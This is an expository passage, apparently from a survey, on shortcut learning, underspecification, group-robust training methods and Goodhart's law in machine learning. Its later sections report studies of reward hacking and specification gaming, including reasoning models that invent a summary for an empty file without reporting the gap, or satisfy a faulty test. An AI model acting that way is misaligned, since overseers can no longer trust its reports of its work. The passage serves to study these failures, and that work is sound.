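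Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a cow, and half the photographs do. It can use the animal's shape or the background, which is either pasture or something else. In $Q$, cows and other animals may stand anywhere, so the background does not help predict the label. Whether the classifier learns to use the background, and why, depends on how well each cue predicts the label in $P$.

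### Both cues fit perfectly

Suppose every cow in $P$ stands on pasture, no other animal does, and shape also identifies every cow. A shape rule and a background rule both reach zero loss on $P$, as does any sensible mixture of them. In $Q$, the shape rule is still perfect, but the background rule does no better than guessing.

As with the stars and moons, more examples from $P$ would not help, because $P$ contains no cows on beaches. A second team of designers might want to detect pasture, whatever animal is standing on it. Their training set could have the same images and labels as the first team's, so any learning method would give both teams the same classifier. That classifier would be wrong for one of the teams when shown a cow on a beach.

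D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on i.i.d. test data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average infection duration $D$. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 10 days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with infections lasting 2 days. Early data cannot distinguish such pairs, so the starting point of the fitting procedure determines which pair it returns. Two pairs that fitted the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

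D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

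Models that perform about equally well can differ in how much they rely on a particular shortcut, such as associating professions with gender. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but 0.3 in others.

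D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a conflict between the training data and the designers' aims were the whole explanation, identically trained models would show the same defects. Variation between seeds is therefore evidence that the loss did not determine which solution a model learned. But most of the fall in accuracy on pixelated images, from 75.9% to 19.7%, was common to all 50 copies, so the choice of seed cannot explain that part. A lack of variation also does not show that the loss favoured the shortcut. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on digits paired with vehicles, the vehicle predicted the label just as well as the digit, but every network used the digit because the learning method was biased towards simple features.

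### The background fits better

Now suppose some photographs are blurred or show only part of the animal, so shape gives the right answer 90% of the time. The background gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent given the label. The table shows how the best rule of each kind performs.

| Cues used | Cross-entropy on $P$ (nats) | Accuracy on $P$ | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
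|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 0.199 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.119 | 95% | 50% |

The last row follows from counting the possible combinations. The cues agree in 86% of photographs, and when they agree they are right 99.4% of the time. In the other 14% they conflict, with only the background right in 9.5% of all photographs and only shape right in 4.5%. The background is therefore right in 68% of conflicts, so the best rule follows it whenever the cues conflict. Adding shape makes the rule's probabilities more accurate, which lowers the loss, but never changes its answer.

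Once backgrounds are random, this rule is right half the time, and its cross-entropy rises to 0.790. A classifier that gave every photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow would have a lower cross-entropy, 0.693. But no learner could improve on the rule by the training standard, and using shape alone instead would raise $R_P$ from 0.119 to 0.325.

D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may know things the photograph does not show, so the marks add information and the rule with the lowest loss has to use them. But the network is meant to help with diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark. The hospital cue in the pneumonia X-rays was of the same kind, since it improved the ranking of patients in the combined data.

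This dataset, unlike the one in which both cues fit perfectly, contains photographs where the cues conflict. These photographs don't reveal the intended rule, because the background gives the correct label in most of them. An unlimited sample from $P$ would show exactly how often each cue is right in $P$, but not which cue will stay reliable elsewhere. If the designers used the classifier only on photographs from $P$, following the background would be the right choice.

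### Shape fits better, but training finds the background

In a third version of the dataset, shape always predicts the label correctly and the background does so 95% of the time. The intended rule now has the lowest possible loss, zero, compared with 0.199 for the background alone. If training still produces a classifier that relies on the background, it has failed to minimise the proxy as well as failing to learn the intended rule. This happened with the linear classifier that Puli and colleagues studied, and the theorem about XOR describes another case.

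An i.i.d. test can in principle detect such a failure, because the background rule scores 95% where 100% is possible. But designers rarely know the best possible score, and 95% may look good. The training loss is even less informative, because a network can also bring it close to zero by using the background and memorising the exceptions.

The fault here lies with the learner, so a different learning method could avoid it without any new information about $Q$.

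### The labels measure something else

Suppose, finally, that nobody checked the photographs for cows, and the label "cow" records only that a photograph came from a dairy farm. A classifier that recognises dairy farms then has zero loss, while one that recognises cows is penalised for every cow on a beach and every empty farmyard. Testing on photographs from another region would not expose the error if their labels came from the same kind of record. The designers would have to compare the labels with what the photographs show.

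Health systems in the United States use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used program that predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

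The program predicted its label well. Its predictions of total costs were well calibrated by race, meaning they matched actual costs for both groups, according to National Academies slides on the study. Cost was a plausible label, because sicker patients tend to cost more. The researchers, quoted by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, said this kind of bias "can arise from reasonable choices". The manufacturer later confirmed the result on data from more than 3.5 million patients.

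*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this problem label bias and lists it separately from bias that comes from a model's design. A better learner would only have predicted costs more accurately, so the remedy was to change what the program predicted. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues showed that using a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity.

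### Birds on the wrong background

In real images, unlike the example of the imaginary cows, nobody can read off how well each cue predicts the label. Researchers can instead change one part of training at a time and see whether the shortcut goes away. Many use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

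In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The 4,795 images are split into 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

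In Waterbirds, the label depends only on the species, so a perfect recogniser of birds would have zero loss, as the shape rule does when shape is always right. Real networks make mistakes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained and tested a ResNet-50 on birds against plain grey in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and it reached 95.5% accuracy on the type of bird it handled worse. Such a network could still lower its loss by using a background that matches the label 95% of the time. So in Waterbirds, the learner misses the best rule and the loss gives the shortcut some advantage.

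### Changing the weight of each group

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x; w), y)\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with a high loss. It then scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

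With the usual training settings, Group DRO made less difference than one might expect. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0% with ordinary training to 76.9% with Group DRO, but on the CelebA hair-colour task it was 41.1% with both. A ResNet-50 classified every Waterbirds training image correctly under either objective. A network that fits every example has almost no training loss in any group, so it nearly minimises both the average loss and the highest group loss.

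Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting all the training images. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, now favoured the majority groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while Group DRO reached 84.6%. Changing the loss had helped little or moderately when the network could memorise the exceptions, which suggests that the fault lay in the learner, but it made a difference of 63 points when the network could not.

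With the best settings found in a wider search, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Its average accuracy, weighted by the size of each group in training, was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training. This slightly lower accuracy on the training distribution fits the calculation for the cows, in which giving up an informative background reduces accuracy on $P$.

A simpler method changes the data but not the loss. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded images at random from the larger groups until every group was the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for their version of Group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. The background no longer predicts the label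 in the balanced set, so using it cannot lower the expected loss.

Balancing works less well when the shortcut appears in only a small part of the data. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, but most sentences contain no such word. Idrissi and colleagues found worst-group accuracy of 68.9% after balancing and 78.0% with Group DRO. They suggest balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because it discards much of the data a classifier could use to learn other features.

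### Replacing the last layer

A neural network's last layer is usually a linear classifier that weights the features computed by earlier layers. A network that relies on the background may have failed to learn features of the bird, or it may have learned them and given them too little weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. They left the other layers unchanged.

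On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as Group DRO's, so the network already contained the features of the bird. In a more extreme test, the researchers removed all the exceptions from the training set, so that every bird appeared on its matching background. The resulting network scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images but about 94% with the backgrounds replaced by grey.

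These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful features for recognising birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder cue in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone. When the digit always matched, a new last layer still worked if the harder cue was clothes or other digits, but worked less well if it was cars and trucks. A simple enough shortcut that is always right can therefore also impair the features a network learns.

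The same seems to be true of texture. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ordinary ResNet-50 using the stylised images that Geirhos and colleagues had made. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on those images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

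### Modelling the whole input

The methods above all use information about which group an image belongs to. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed what the model learns instead. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of the label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$. A *generative classifier* learns how probable the image is given the label, $p(x \mid y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

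$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and had the model remove the noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given the label "landbird". They chose the label that produced the smaller error.

A generative model is less prone to gradient starvation because it has to account for everything in the picture, so the background alone never brings its loss close to zero. Li and colleagues measured the gradients on a text dataset and found that those from majority examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but stayed at about the same level for the generative one.

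On Waterbirds, the generative classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. Both models were trained from scratch, so their scores are not comparable with those of networks that started from ImageNet weights. The two models also had different architectures. A cleaner comparison, on toxic comment detection, used the same architecture for both methods. The generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

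Li and colleagues also used artificial data to test when the method works. The core feature could separate the classes almost perfectly, while a larger shortcut feature matched the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. Its generative counterpart, linear discriminant analysis, gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 examples. When the researchers added noise to the core feature, so that it could classify only about 95% of examples correctly, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both the training distribution and the minority group.

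This pattern suggests that using a generative classifier can correct the problem when a learner misses the best rule. It helps less when the core feature is unreliable and the shortcut adds useful information.

### Comparing several sources of data

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a classifier to use cues that are equally reliable in several sets of training data, called environments. Suppose the cow photographs come from two collections of equal size. The background indicates the correct label for 92% of the photographs in one and 98% in the other, while shape does so for 90% in both. A classifier that uses shape can assign a probability of 90% and be calibrated in both collections, but a classifier that uses the background has no single probability that is calibrated in both. The average, 95%, is too high for the first collection and too low for the second.

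The usual version of IRM turns this difference into a penalty:

$$\min_{h}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(h) + \lambda \big( \nabla_{c}\, R_e(c \cdot h)\,\big|_{c=1} \big)^2 \Big]$$

$R_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $c$ is a number that multiplies all the classifier's output scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a classifier is too confident in one environment, lowering $c$ slightly would reduce its loss there, so the gradient is not zero and the penalty applies. The penalty is zero only if no small change in $c$ would reduce the loss in any environment.

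*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on three text datasets, with three ways of producing a shortcut in each. In one version, they flipped 20% of the labels, then inserted a word into each text that matched the resulting label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the word always indicated the wrong label. On film descriptions labelled "thriller" or "romance", accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 72.8% with IRM. Across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM raised accuracy on the shifted test data by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowered it on data like the training set by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

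In the flipped-label version, even a perfect reader of the film descriptions could match only about 80% of the labels, so the inserted word was informative in the same way as the cow's background. IRM therefore helped even though using the shortcut would have lowered the average loss. However, the experiments favoured the method, because the researchers designed the environments so that the shortcut's strength varied and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies using natural environments, such as different genres of text, found little or no advantage over ordinary training.

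### What the extra information supplies

The methods tested on Waterbirds differ in how much their designers had to know about the shortcut. The percentages are worst-group accuracies, and each baseline comes from the same study as the method beside it.

| Method | Extra information used in training | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing groups (Idrissi and colleagues) | Group of every training image | 85.5% | 89.1% |
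| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Group of every training image | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| New last layer (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A small set with known groups | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Generative classifier (Li and colleagues) | None | 32.2% | 79.4% |

The baselines use some of this information too, though less obviously. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ordinary training by trying many settings and choosing those with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which required group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The Waterbirds validation set is also balanced, like the test set, so it is already a sample of the conditions the designers care about. Only Li and colleagues chose their settings without such information.

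Designers who know the groups can put into the training objective what $P$ leaves out. When they divide the birds by background, they are judging that the background should not matter, and balancing the groups then creates a training distribution in which the background does not help the classifier. Balancing groups defined by an irrelevant property, such as whether the file name had an even number of letters, would leave the shortcut in place. IRM needs somebody to supply environments in which the shortcut's strength varies, although nobody has to name the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM reduces to ordinary training when the environments are identical, as they would be if one split an i.i.d. sample at random.

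Group labels also have limits when both cues fit the training data perfectly. If no cow in the training set stands on a beach, there are no photographs in that group to balance or give more weight. The designers would have to collect or create some, or build their preference for shape into the learner. A generative classifier would model both the animal and the pasture, but the data would give it no reason to drop either.

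None of these methods would have corrected the health-care program as long as its label was cost. Even if its training data had been balanced between Black and White patients, it would still have learned to predict what each patient would cost.

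## Does optimising harder make the failure worse?

A better learner would have made the health-care program more accurate about costs without making it better at finding sick patients. Many people expect a worse result, in which the harder one optimises a flawed measure, the less it reflects what one wanted. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody tries to use it for control. A later and better-known version says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

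Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who wants to raise a goal $G$ but can only observe a metric $M$. They distinguish four ways in which optimising $M$ can break the statistical relation between the two.

### Four variants under a fixed loss

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever a metric is inexact. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, choosing whatever has the highest $M$ also selects for lucky noise, even with a fixed loss. Suppose a team tests many classifiers on 2,000 images and picks the best. At an accuracy of about 90%, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points. If the classifiers' true accuracies vary by the same amount, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck.

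That example concerns sampling error, but a shortcut fits a related model in the same paper, in which the metric has an additional cause $X$ that has nothing to do with the goal:

$$M \sim \mathcal{N}(X + G,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $X$ could be the help a classifier gets from the background of a photograph. Selecting for a high score then selects for using the background as well as for recognising the animal. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a worse form of the regressional effect, or as an extremal effect if $X$ does not behave like ordinary noise.

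*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Training pushes a classifier's weights into an unusual region, where this may happen. Among half-trained networks, a lower training loss may be a good sign of better recognition, but among networks that fit every example, it may only reflect how confidently they have memorised the exceptions. Training does not change the inputs, however. If a classifier is given an image of a cow on a beach, a person has changed the conditions.

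In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention changes the relation between the proxy and the goal. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind there. Most versions require an influence channel, because something has to change the inputs or the labels, but one does not. If a teacher trains all pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests may become less correlated, because a shared cause of both now varies less. Training many networks until they all recognise ordinary images about equally well could have a similar effect. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones.

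*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as the people in the story of colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A photographer who wanted pictures classified as horses could add the source tag, but then the inputs would depend on the classifier's outputs and the loss would no longer be fixed.

### Regulators, agents and proxies

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that Goodhart's law and similar observations in economics, ecology and neuroscience describe a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their opening example, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid residents for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the city and some people bred rats for the reward.

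In this account, a *regulator* is anything that pursues a goal by giving feedback to *agents*. The feedback depends on a *proxy*, which is an output or property of the agents. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, the rat catchers were the agents and the number of tails was the proxy. Agents do not have to be conscious or even active, but they must have several ways to produce the proxy. For artificial intelligence, John and colleagues list the objective function as the proxy and a system's potential strategies as the agents.

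They argue that a pressure towards failure arises when there is feedback based on the proxy and the system is complex enough that some causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. Ordinary classifier training meets both conditions. The candidate rules are the agents, the gradient supplies the feedback, and a rule can lower the loss by using either the animal or the background.

In this account, optimisation pressure makes the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, but this effect is harder to find in a classifier. With a fixed loss, every possible rule has one expected loss on the training distribution and one under the conditions the designers care about. Training changes which rule the classifier uses, but it doesn't change either expected loss for any given rule. John and colleagues point out that even random changes in the environment tend to separate a proxy from its goal,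 but that optimisation also steers a system towards environments where the two diverge. The bounty did this by causing people to breed rats, whereas training a horse classifier did not cause anyone to put tags on photographs.

In replying to commentaries on their article, the authors distinguished two kinds of proxy failure. In *closed* proxy failure, the only kind their original definition covered, optimisation makes the proxy worse. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimisation. The health-care program is a clear open case, since costs were an unequal measure of illness before anyone trained a model on them. The source tag is another, because it was in the photographs from the start. Relying more on the proxy may still help in an open case but tends to do harm in a closed one.

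One of the commentaries compares proxies with heuristics, the rules of thumb people use in place of difficult judgements. For instance, people may judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Both proxies and heuristics can fail because the same signal can arise in several ways. But the commentary argues that feedback does not cause heuristics to fail. Heavy media coverage of an event can mislead a person about its frequency, but using the heuristic doesn't make it less reliable. The commentary suggests that this is because a person's memory, unlike the rat catchers employed by the officials, has no goals that conflict with those of the system it serves.

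John and colleagues agree that shared goals protect against proxy failure, and that doctors who already want to diagnose heart attacks correctly are a good example. But they hesitate to count heuristics as proxies. They define a proxy as a single quantity, partly to connect their account to the mathematics of optimisation and partly because feedback seems to need such a quantity to amplify anything.

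A shortcut shares features with both. Once training is over, the rule "pasture means cow" behaves like a heuristic, in that it works in familiar surroundings, fails in others and does not get worse with use. But the classifier learned the rule from feedback on a single number, the loss. The commentary's explanation in terms of goals does not apply here, because a background and a set of weights have no interests that could agree or conflict with the designers'. A shortcut would also be a closed failure if further optimisation made the classifier rely on it more, at the expense of the goal.

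### How a true reward rises and then falls

Researchers have studied that pattern most directly in reinforcement learning. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. They gave each one a true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, then recorded the true reward as they optimised each proxy harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

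Their explanation is geometric. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

which is linear in $\eta^\pi$. The possible values of $\eta^\pi$ form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Suppose optimisation starts inside it and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

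This argument does not require the agent's actions to affect its later states, so it also applies to a classifier. Suppose the data consist of three photographs that make up 20%, 20% and 60% of all examples, and the third has the wrong label. The classifier starts by giving both possible labels a probability of one half, so its true accuracy is 50%. The steepest path moves equal amounts of probability, measured as a share of all examples, towards each photograph's recorded label. Once the classifier always labels the two rarer photographs correctly, its true accuracy is 60% and its accuracy on the recorded labels is 80%. After that, it can improve on the recorded labels only by getting the mislabelled photograph wrong more often. When its accuracy on the recorded labels reaches 100%, its true accuracy has fallen to 40%.

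Performance on the goal can therefore rise and then fall without an influence channel. This happens when the changes that help the goal run out before the changes that harm it. Influence may still make the effect stronger, since Karwowski and colleagues found smaller drops in myopic agents, which are trained to give less weight to later rewards.

They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

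Whether optimisation does harm overall also depends on where it starts. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both non-negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for somebody who started with 3 of each but a small gain for somebody who started with 2 of each. A classifier with random initial weights is usually no better than chance, so even one that learns a shortcut may be more useful than it was before training.

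### The order in which a classifier learns its cues

The cow photographs can produce either kind of curve. In the version where shape is right 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, the best rules of each kind have these cross-entropies:

| Cues used | Loss on the training distribution | Loss with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Shape | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Background | 0.199 | 1.524 |
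| Both | 0.119 | 0.790 |

If a classifier learned shape first and the background later, its loss with random backgrounds would fall to 0.325 and then rise to 0.790, which is Goodhart's curve. If it learned the background first, that loss would rise to 1.524 and then fall to 0.790 as it learned shape. In both cases, the training loss would fall at every step and the final rule would be the same.

The experiments on availability and simplicity suggest that the classifier will often learn the background first. If so, early training does the most damage and later training repairs some of it, which is the reverse of what Goodhart's law predicts. The repair is partial here because the final rule still follows the background whenever the two cues conflict.

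### Larger models

A larger model can fit its training data more closely, so changing model size is one way to vary how far training lowers the loss. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on the hair-colour and waterbird tasks. They weighted each example in inverse proportion to its group's size, so that the four groups counted equally. The loss is still fixed, because the weights do not depend on the model's answers. The table shows test error on the group where each model did worst. The artificial data contained 3,000 examples, of which 90% fitted the shortcut.

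| Data | Best smaller model | Models large enough to fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as models grew, but worst-group performance on Waterbirds rose and then fell. It was best with 90 random features, among models with 1 to 10,000.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the fall to memorisation. A small model that relied on the background would get the heavily weighted exceptions wrong and have a high training loss. A large model can reach zero training error by using the background for most examples and memorising the exceptions, which takes less memorising than using a less informative core feature would. In the artificial data, the harm disappeared when the researchers either made the shortcut feature uninformative or made the majority and minority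 groups equal in size.

Part of this failure is closer to overfitting than to pure shortcut learning. The large models correctly classified every blond man in the CelebA training set but misclassified most of those in the test set, so their training loss was a poor estimate of their loss even on new examples from the same group. Because the shortcut worked for most of the training set, the models had to memorise only the few examples where it failed.

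The rise and fall also depended on the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group error was high at every model size under ordinary training. This agrees with the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which smaller networks lost as much performance at new hospitals as larger ones. Constraining a network can even do harm, as the strong penalty on large weights did under ordinary training in the earlier Group DRO experiments.

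*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that o.o.d. accuracy often rises with i.i.d. accuracy, which is evidence that better models usually cope better with new conditions. This is compatible with the results for larger models, because it concerns average accuracy and they concern accuracy on the worst group. Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 90% to 96% on photographs where the background is helpful and lowers it from 74% to 70% where it is misleading. With 95% helpful backgrounds, as in the training data, average accuracy rises from 89.2% to 94.7%. On a new test set with equal numbers of each, it still rises, from 82% to 83%. The model's decline on photographs where the shortcut fails is visible only in the worst-group accuracy.

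A rising i.i.d. score can therefore reflect better use of the core feature, more use of the shortcut, or both. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) supports the second possibility by proving a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training set. The paper measures this reliance by how much the model's output still varies with the label when only the spurious feature carries information about the label.

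### Longer training and pretraining

Longer training helped in some experiments but not in others. In the XOR simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the network began to learn the core feature later in training. Longer training did not help in the linear example by Puli and colleagues, and it did not restore the curved boundary that Pezeshki and colleagues had caused their network to lose.

Much of this difference is probably due to the supply of exceptions to the shortcut. The XOR simulations drew new examples at every step, so new exceptions kept appearing. The other two experiments reused a fixed set of examples, which a network can fit without using the core feature. In both cases the classifier relied on the shortcut early in training, and the question was whether it would recover.

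Pretraining a network on a different and usually larger dataset changes which features it can easily use when it starts learning the task. The effect depends on what the network learned in pretraining. In the 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues, a transformer trained on images with text was much better at recognising whole objects than one of the same size trained on ordinary labels. On Waterbirds, ordinary training did far better on the worst group in a study that started from ImageNet weights than in one that started from scratch, although other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Pretraining can also supply a shortcut, as CLIP's did with the logo on pictures of garbage trucks.

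Classifiers can show the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues measured, but the clearest case combines a weighted loss, few exceptions to the shortcut and a model large enough to memorise them. Under ordinary training, the shortcut usually appears early, and further optimisation may reduce it, leave it unchanged or bring the training loss so close to zero that the shortcut can't be detected from the loss.

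### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

Results from language models trained to reason step by step are more consistent. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete several pieces of work from separate files, but the file that should describe an article to summarise is empty. The model is told that a program will check only whether every answer is present and in the right format. It games the specification if it invents a summary and doesn't report the problem. In another, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.

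The researchers compared four pairs of models with publicly available weights. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning, mostly on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In every pair, the second model gamed the specification more often than the first, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others.

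Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed the specification more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one task in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort, so gaming did not rise steadily with reasoning effort.

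Greater ability explains some of the increase after reinforcement learning, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it produced. They measured how often the models gamed tasks, not how useful the models were overall, so their results do not show a fall in true performance like the one in the artificial environments. They compared models only before and after the additional training, so it is still unknown whether the rate of gaming rises gradually or jumps at some point.

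## Is shortcut learning the same failure as specification gaming?

Some writers use one name for both failures. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list "specification gaming" and "clever Hans" as other terms for reward hacking. Other writers sort these failures by cause, which usually separates classifiers that learn shortcuts from agents that game their reward.

### Where researchers have drawn the line

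Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as shortcut learning by agents. Their example is an algorithm that was meant to play Tetris but paused the game so that it could never lose. This example fits their own definition of a shortcut poorly, because the algorithm fails to play even the game it learned on. They also mention robots that adapt to the particular details of the simulation they learn in and then fail in the real world, an example that fits the definition well.

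Victoria Krakovna, first author of *Specification gaming*, has kept a public list of examples since 2018. Most concern agents in games and simulations, or virtual creatures bred by evolutionary algorithms, but a few concern classifiers. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* describes two from the early list. In one, networks that had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones relied on the two kinds appearing in alternating order. In the other, a model for judging skin lesions treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer.

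A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, still contains the mushrooms, and also the Pinball agent that nudged the table. It no longer includes the ruler case, and it links to a separate list for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system's skills carry over to new situations but the goal it learned does not do so as its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes this as a specific form of robustness failure for learning algorithms.

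Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say that goal misgeneralisation, unlike specification gaming, can occur even when the specification is correct. In their example, a simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and the reward was correct throughout. During training, the agent could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected negative reward.

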